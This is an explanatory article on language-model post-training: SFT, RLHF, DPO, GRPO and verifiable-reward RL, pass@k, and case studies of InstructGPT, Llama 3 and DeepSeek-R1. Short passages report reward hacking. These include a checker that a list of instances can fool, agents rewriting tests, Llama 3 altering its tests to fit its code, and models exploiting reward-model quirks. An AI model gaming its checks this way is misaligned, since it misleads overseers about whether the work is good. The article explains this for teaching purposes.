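# Post-training pipelines for language models and their contribution to capability gains

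## What post-training is and where a model's capability can come from

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until those probabilities fit a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions, works through math problems or repairs software.

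Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call post-training design "a central source of capability differences among frontier systems". They base this on developers' reports about their own systems. These reports usually describe models in which several things changed at once, so working out how much post-training added takes some care.

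### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model, which may well respond to a quiz question with more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists on the web. The answer may still be in the model's weights, and putting a few worked examples before the question will often get the model to give it. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

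Mid-training, or continued pretraining, is further next-token training on selected data. It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training data mixes general text with code, mathematics and text in instruction format, and the phase is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning. *ReMiT* (2026) also identifies it by the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and falls from its plateau to nearly zero as the better data is introduced.

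The choice of text at this stage can matter a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports separate runs that trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on different text, using only next-token prediction. Before these runs, the model solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. It solved 20.5% after training on 150 billion tokens from DeepSeek's own collection of mathematical text, but only 2.7% after 150 billion tokens from a corpus made up mostly of scientific preprints.

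Developers now also include written-out reasoning in mid-training, and Lambert says it is unclear whether a "true base model", one with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists in public or inside the labs. In 2026, the "base model" used for comparison has therefore often had a good deal of training on reasoning already.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step that everyone counts as post-training, though it overlaps with mid-training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the SFT set for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, held about a million examples. Other models, such as GPT-4o, generated most of them. Training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another is called distillation, so a good deal of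 SFT is also distillation.

Imitation needs somebody to produce the good answer, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Preference optimisation builds on such comparisons. In the older form, developers train a reward model on them, so that it gives the winner of each pair the higher score. In the usual formulation, the chance that answer a beats answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to raise that score. The textbook writes the objective as

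maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this step, and KL measures how far their probabilities have drifted apart. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that drifts far enough will find text that the stand-in overrates. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of 2022, made SFT, reward model and RLHF the standard order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and adjusts the weights straight from the pairs.

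Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check against the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR, at the very end of training. The large runs of 2026, by Lambert's account, cover around a million environments and on balance take more compute than pretraining. An environment is a task together with the tools, files and checker needed to attempt and score it. The harness (some sources say scaffold) is the software that gives the model those tools and runs it as an agent. A rollout is one complete attempt, including tool calls. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, in which rollouts took a median of 2 minutes and one turn for instruction following, and 93 minutes and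 249 turns for software engineering.

Many recent recipes end with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and is trained to match a teacher's token probabilities on that text. Developers use it to merge several specialist models into one. DeepSeek pretrained its V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion tokens and describes the post-training that followed as the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation.

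Zhao and colleagues sort these methods by who wrote the text that the model learns from. SFT and most DPO are off-policy, meaning that the text comes from outside and can contain behaviour the model would hardly ever produce by itself. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own fresh attempts, including its typical mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* tested the difference in a small experiment that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers only. One version sampled the answers from a fixed early copy of the model, and the other sampled them from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, as expected while the early copy and the current model were nearly the same, but later in training the version using fresh samples did clearly better.

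### One turn of the loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model runs as a cycle because new attempts from the model are useful for training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers this cycle stage by stage, drawing on 301 studies.

A turn starts with the choice of tasks, and their difficulty for the particular model matters a lot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by sampling up to 256 answers to each problem and recording the position of the first correct one. A problem counts as easy if the first answer is correct, and problems with no correct answer in 256 are put in a separate class.

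Next, the model attempts each chosen task several times. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions. For agent tasks, each attempt needs its own working environment, and a few very long rollouts can leave expensive hardware idle after the rest of the batch has finished.

Rollouts are then scored. Reward models and language models acting as judges can assess qualities that have no executable test, such as helpfulness, but they have biases, such as favoring long answers. Programmatic verifiers (tests, parsers, proof checkers) have different problems. A test may fail because a service was down, which wrongly gives the rollout a zero; some pipelines discard such rollouts. A test can also pass bad work. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which the checker compared a proposed rule only with the instances shown, so a plain list of those instances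 scored as well as the rule itself. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An agent that can edit files may even rewrite the tests.

The update changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts. This cycle of sampling, scoring and updating can repeat thousands of times in a run. Whether it works can depend on implementation details. When MiniMax trained its M1 model, the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the weights gave different probabilities for the same tokens. The reward did not grow until the engineers computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision.

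Developers periodically evaluate a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, on tasks outside the training set. They can't rely on the training reward instead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma extended it from 36 samples to 500. A rising average can also hide problems that the older checkpoint solved and the newer one does not. Developers examine the failures, repair scorers, collect or generate new tasks that target the model's weaknesses, and train again. They may well continue from an earlier checkpoint, because the latest is not always the best.

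### How a score becomes an update

The method behind the update is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions. Here that is the language model, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook, reduces the idea to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights θ to make token a more likely after text s. The number Ψ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive, makes it less likely if Ψ is negative, and leaves the weights unchanged if Ψ is zero.

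Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute Ψ. Usually it is an advantage: how much better this attempt did than an average one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in InstructGPT, estimates the average with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to save that expense. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each one with the group:

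A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes every token in the two correct rollouts more likely and every token in the two wrong ones less likely. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one less than the group size gives ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) warns that the estimate depends on this convention.)

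With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In general, if a fraction q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1−q)). Rarer successes therefore get larger advantages, and a single success in a group of 64 gets about +7.9.

Credit assignment is crude because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too, and such errors average out only over many rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. Its full objective limits how much one batch can raise a token's probability and keeps a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

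Suppose now that all four rollouts fail. The rewards and their mean are all 0, so R_i − mean is 0 for each rollout and every advantage is zero. If all four succeed, the rewards and their mean are all 1, and the advantages are again zero. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward contributes nothing to the update in either case, because it doesn't distinguish better behaviour from worse within the group. A KL penalty, if there is one, can still move the weights, but only back towards the old model.

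How often this happens follows from the solve rate p. If attempts are independent, a group of G rollouts fails entirely with probability (1−p)^G and succeeds entirely with probability p^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything:

| Solve rate per attempt | Mixed group with 8 rollouts | Mixed group with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
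| 50% | 99% | practically 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

Verma devotes a chapter to rewards that stay at zero and recommends partial credit, so that a half-right attempt scores higher than an entirely wrong one. The opposite problem, prompts the model always solves, grows as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, shows the number of these prompts rising steadily during a run, so that each batch holds fewer tasks the model can still learn from. The system therefore keeps sampling and discards prompts with accuracy 0 or 1 until the batch is full. This keeps the updates steady but requires more sampling, and it does nothing for the tasks the model cannot yet solve. For those, *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reviews attempts to compute advantages from the failed answers, to revise those answers using the correct solution, or to bring in outside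 guidance.

### Several attempts at one problem: pass@k

Whether a hard task gives any signal depends on the chance of at least one success in several tries. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For independent attempts with solve rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@k is 5% at k = 1, about 40% at k = 10 (1 − 0.95^10), and about 99.4% at k = 100 (1 − 0.95^100). This matters for GRPO because a prompt gives no gradient when none of its N rollouts passes the verifier, a case *LatentRevise* (2026) calls "zero-hit".

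*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure relies on the tests to pick out a correct program. A further fine-tuned version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests selected the program and 44.5% when the researchers took the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Pass@100 therefore measures what the model can produce in a hundred attempts, which is much more than a user gets without a way to identify the correct program.

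Estimating p from a number of samples and putting the estimate into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and k = 2, so the true value is 0.75. Two samples give an estimated p of 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula turns these into 0, 0.75 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.625. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of the n samples includes a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example, it averages exactly 0.75. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. For one of their models, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

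Two models can have the same average benchmark score but very different abilities. A model that solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, as does a model that always solves five of them and never solves the rest. At k = 100, the first model reaches 99.4%, while the second stays at 5%. Researchers therefore compare pass@k across a range of k to study what reinforcement learning changed. If pass@1 rises but pass@100 doesn't, training has probably increased the frequency of solutions the model could already find, which is elicitation. A rise at large k is evidence of a new ability but not proof, because the model may already have had the ability at a rate too low to detect. A solve rate of one in 10,000 gives only about a 2.5% chance of a success in 256 attempts.

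### Architecture, pretrained weights and pipeline

Comparing two models requires separating three sources of capability. The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how it relates distant tokens to one another, and whether it uses all of its weights to process each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only some of its weights for each token. Its "mixture-of-experts" layers each hold 384 selectable sub-networks and activate six of them per token, plus one that is always on. The pretrained weights are the network's weights after pretraining and mid-training. The post-training pipeline consists of the data, environments, scoring and evaluation used after those stages, and the algorithm that connects them.

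Research papers focus mostly on the algorithm, perhaps more than it deserves. *DeepSeekMath* splits every training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO all fit this scheme. The algorithm only sets the number that multiplies each token's gradient. The data source determines which texts appear in the batch, and the reward function determines which of them should score high.

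Post-training changes the model's weights, as pretraining does, and nobody can pick out the final weights that came from reinforcement learning. Separating the contributions of pretraining and post-training therefore means asking which step produced a gain. The cleanest way to answer is to change one step and leave the others alone. Lambert (2025), in the same textbook, gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average over a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 with new post-training, while the bulk of the pretraining stayed the same. Some of a gain like this can come from formatting, since a model that puts its final answer where the grader looks for it will score higher without being any better at the task.

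Other gains require no change to the weights. A better harness, more attempts per task, or more time to reason can each raise an agent's score. If a developer releases new weights together with a new harness, the published score reflects the combined effect of both.

To compare different kinds of improvement on one scale, researchers sometimes use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match an improvement obtained in another way. A gain of five means that five times the pretraining compute would have produced the same score. The unit is useful, but contributions often don't combine as simply as it implies. Suppose better pretraining lifts the solve rate on a set of hard tasks from 0.5% to 5%. With groups of eight rollouts, the share of groups that provide any learning signal rises from 4% to 34%, so the same reinforcement learning run,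 with the same tasks and algorithm, has more than eight times as much to learn from. Crediting the whole subsequent gain to reinforcement learning would overlook the contribution of better pretraining. A starting model's score before reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after SFT did not reliably end up ahead after reinforcement learning; pass@k at large k was among the better predictors.

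## InstructGPT and Llama 3: pipelines built on human feedback

The sequence of SFT, reward model and RLHF that InstructGPT made standard came from a narrower OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took about 123,000 posts to which the writers had added a short summary, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate those summaries. Contractors then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, each pair drawn from the same post. The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' choices, and used PPO to train the summariser to raise the predicted score.

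Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from length, since raters tended to like longer summaries and the feedback models drifted to the longest length allowed, according to OpenAI's own report on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Controlling for length lowered the 6.7B feedback model's preference rate from 70% to 65%.

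A bigger problem with reading this as a test of feedback against model size is that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of better human data. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised work, while the imitation models learned from what Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries.

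The researchers also measured what happens when training optimises a model too strongly against a reward model. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point. They trained a series of summarisers with different KL penalties, which let some drift much further than others. Raters liked the lightly optimised summarisers. With further optimisation, the predicted score kept rising while the raters' opinion fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

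### InstructGPT's three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted to its models. They started from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3B, 6B and 175B) and hired about 40 contractors.

The first step was SFT on about 13,000 prompts, each with an answer written by a contractor. Contractors also wrote most of these prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The second step used about 33,000 prompts to train a 6B reward model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The third step was PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts. It needed no human labels because the reward model scored every answer, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its SFT version.

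Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Training the final 175B InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What the raters' preference measured

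The result is good evidence that InstructGPT was more useful to the people judging it. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed none of the training prompts. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the 40 trainers, so the model had not just learned those trainers' tastes.

The 1.3B InstructGPT model did not necessarily know more than the 175B GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it replied with more story requests. InstructGPT wrote the story, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was English. GPT-3's reply was in fluent French, so it failed here because it did not treat the request as an instruction to follow. GPT-3 also answered a question about a short piece of code only roughly half the time, while InstructGPT answered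 more reliably.

A further comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the gain was elicitation. When the researchers put a carefully chosen set of examples before the instruction, GPT-3 did better, and InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. In the reward-model formula given earlier, those rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the prompt closed about half the gap without any training. The other half may well include elicitation that this prompt missed.

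On some public benchmarks InstructGPT got worse. After PPO, scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(x)]

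Here x is text from the pretraining data, and γ is the weight on the new term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict that text well. The term reduced the performance drops on all the affected benchmarks and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, with little change in the raters' preferences, but DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

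Human ratings and benchmark scores could disagree because they measured performance on different tasks. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in public benchmarks, made up about 18%. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of benchmark tasks phrased as instructions.

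The tax also depended on model size. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to models of up to 52B parameters. Small models lost accuracy on standard benchmarks. The two largest gained when they saw only the question, and did about as well as before when worked examples came first. That pattern suggests elicitation again, because with examples in the prompt the untrained model already did as well. The one benchmark on which the large models did not improve was TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. (The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, which may have made it a better fit for large models than for small ones.)

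### From a single pass to a loop

Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps could be repeated, with people comparing outputs of the newest model. In practice, most of their comparisons used outputs from the SFT models, so InstructGPT's training was close to a single pass.

Bai and colleagues regularly retrained their models on new human feedback. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a model before any RLHF. The next 52,000 were collected with rejection sampling, in which the model usually wrote 16 replies and a reward model chose which to show. The last 22,000 came from RLHF models that the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old, trained new reward models on the mixture, and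 used those to train new RLHF models. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, they kept several versions in use at once.

They did this because reward models became unreliable at high scores. In one experiment they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one while using the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the answers higher than the independent one did, so part of the apparent progress came from the language model exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of very good answers in the training data, which left the reward model few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. The task also gets harder as answers improve.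 Their final reward model picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on the first batch of data, 70% on the second and 67% on the last.

To test whether fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used only the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The quantity of data can't explain this preference, but the later comparisons may also have come from better crowdworkers. The workforce changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved.

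### Llama 3's six rounds

By 2024 the loop was the normal way to organise a large project. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with up to 405B parameters, describes six rounds of post-training. A round went roughly like this:

1. Annotators held conversations with the current models. For each prompt they saw responses from two different models, chose one, and marked how much better it was on a four-level scale. They could also edit the winner into a third, still better response.
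2. Engineers trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs that the annotators had judged nearly equal.
3. The best current model wrote between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one.
4. Engineers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses, together with synthetic data aimed at particular skills and a small amount of human-written material.
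5. They trained the result further with DPO, mainly on the newest preference data.

The third step uses rejection sampling again, this time to produce training data. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer to a prompt in one attempt out of ten. The chance of getting at least one excellent answer is 65% with ten samples and 96% with 30. If the reward model scores that answer highest, SFT trains the model to give such answers on its first attempt more often. This moves pass@1 towards pass@30. The method doesn't help with prompts where all 30 attempts are bad, and its results depend on how accurately the reward model scores answers. Meta's team saw no gains from rejection sampling for tool use and left it out there.

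Since SFT started from the pretrained model in each round, much of the progress probably carried over through the data. A better model generated better candidate responses, an improved reward model selected among them, and the next model was trained on the selected responses.

Old preference data loses value as the model improves, which is why each round collected more. The first model's outputs are mostly low-scoring text, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, and the scores of a reward model trained on them drift away from human preferences once a later model writes better text. The 2020 summarisation project shows a similar decline with ROUGE, a fixed, standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with human raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback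 models.

The age of the preference data affects DPO more directly, because the model learns only from the pairs it receives. Pairs from an old model mostly show mistakes that the new one no longer makes, and few of the mistakes it does make. Llama 3's engineers therefore used all the preference data for the reward model but mainly the latest batches for DPO. They also had annotators write more complex prompts as the model improved. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which documents an iterative form of DPO for open-source developers, adds that new samples cover kinds of responses missing from the original dataset.

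However, training the 405B model on its own generated programming data did not help and sometimes made it worse, although the 8B and 70B models improved a lot on data from a larger model. The engineers got past this by running the code. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, received the error messages when something failed, and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check, about a million, went into the SFT data. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The check was imperfect, since the model could also change its tests to fit its code. But a crash provides information that the model's own assessment of the program does not, and RLVR later relied much more heavily on this kind of outside check.

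Meta's team said post-training should make the model "know what it knows", and did not try to teach it many facts at this stage. They took passages from the pretraining data, had the model write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question. Where the answers were consistently detailed and wrong, they trained the model to decline. This makes a model more trustworthy without adding to its knowledge. The model also had a great deal of ability before the first round of post-training. The pretrained 405B model already solved 89.0% of GSM8K's school math problems and 53.8% of MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

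### How DPO works

In DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the loss for one preference pair, which training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b)) ] )

Here a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. The model in training gives the whole of answer a probability π(a), and the frozen copy gives it probability π_ref(a). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the same as in the reward-model formula. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the probability of the rejected one.

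The formula follows from the RLHF objective. For a fixed reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the same prompt. Substituting this into the formula for the chance that a beats b gives the expression inside the loss. The constant cancels because that chance depends only on r(a) − r(b). The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, and its implied reward for an answer reflects how much more likely the answer has become than it was under π_ref.

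At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that people prefer a to b is 50%. Llama 3 used β = 0.1. If training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the bracket is about 4.6 and the implied chance rises to 61%. For a response of 284 tokens, the average in Llama 3's preference data, raising each token's probability by 0.8% makes the whole response ten times more likely.

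The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. Llama 3's engineers countered this by adding a small term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. They also excluded formatting markers from the loss. The same markers appear in both answers, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, which the engineers suspected made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

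The Llama 3 team also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. This finding applies to learning from human preferences, where a dataset of preference pairs already exists. It doesn't show what works best when a program can check any number of new attempts by the model.

### What replaced these pipelines

Post-training came to centre on checkable tasks soon afterwards. According to Lambert, recipes in 2024 added more stages to InstructGPT's three and introduced RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1 then made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage in 2025. Llama 3 used an early approach related to the merged specialist models of 2026. Meta trained a separate code expert on a trillion tokens, mostly code, and used it to collect annotations and generate training examples for the main model.

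Since InstructGPT, post-training has overtaken pretraining in its use of compute. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in the last quarter of 2026, and pretraining 7%.

For work that has no test to run, reinforcement learning environments in 2026 rely heavily on language models as graders.

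## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning gains on a fixed base model, and their transfer to smaller ones

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts network with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and then made three models from it: V3, a conventional assistant; R1-Zero, post-trained only with reinforcement learning; and R1, post-trained in four stages. This is close to a controlled comparison of post-training methods, because all three models share an architecture and a set of pretrained weights, so differences between them come from post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work; Nature published this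 version in September 2025.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model could discover, so they skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to the base model. In a short template, they told the model to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own pair of tags, but gave no advice on how to reason.

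Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Two equally weighted rules scored every attempt. One compared the final answer with the known answer or, for coding questions, ran the program against tests. The other checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

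DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit reward models in large runs. The supplement to the Nature paper describes other approaches that failed. One was to score each reasoning step separately, which DeepSeek had tried in *DeepSeekMath*, but it is hard to define a step and to judge whether a given step is right. Another was a tree search inspired by the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a second model to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search.

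RLHF usually penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. In the R1-Zero run this penalty was weak (β was 0.001), and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the copy with the latest model, which let the model drift far from the base over the whole run. The choice of GRPO probably mattered less. In a side test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close once the researchers tuned one parameter.

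The headline result is on AIME 2024, a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. The average human entrant scores 37.8%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the model's accuracy to 86.7%. (A lower final figure, 71.0%, comes from the first preprint, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats it. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has 77.9%, as does the Nature paper.)

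The starting score of 15.6% is a weak baseline because a base model has not been trained to answer questions. V3, which adds conventional post-training to the same weights, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's advantage over V3 is about 39 points, compared with 62 over the base model, but that is still very large for a change in post-training alone.

The base model was also strong enough for the method to work. At a solve rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of 16 sampled answers contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, compared with about 15% at a solve rate of 1%. On MATH's competition problems, accuracy on the three easiest of five levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

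### Longer answers

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule rewarded length. If attempts that include checking or a second approach are right more often, GRPO makes them more likely, and they take more tokens.

Guo and colleagues attribute this growth purely to the model's "intrinsic adaptation". That seems too strong, because the developers also raised the length limit for each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. Some of the final score therefore came from letting the model write more.

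The researchers also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose five- to seven-fold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The rise suggests more reflection, but longer answers contain more words of every kind, so the count alone doesn't show that reflection made up a larger share of the text.

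Generating more text helps some models more than others. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used under 7,000 on the simple problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts and taking the most common answer barely raised its score, though it used more tokens in total than R1. The supplement attributes this to the attempts being independent, so a later one can't correct an earlier one. GPT-4o is a different model with different pretraining, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training less well than the comparison with V3 does.

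### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was not a usable product. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and on IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions, it scored 46.6, below the base model's 58.6. R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and repair the rest. The researchers published scores for the checkpoint after each stage, which they call Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 and R1:

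| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1: cold-start SFT | Dev2: reasoning RL | Dev3: second SFT | R1: final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
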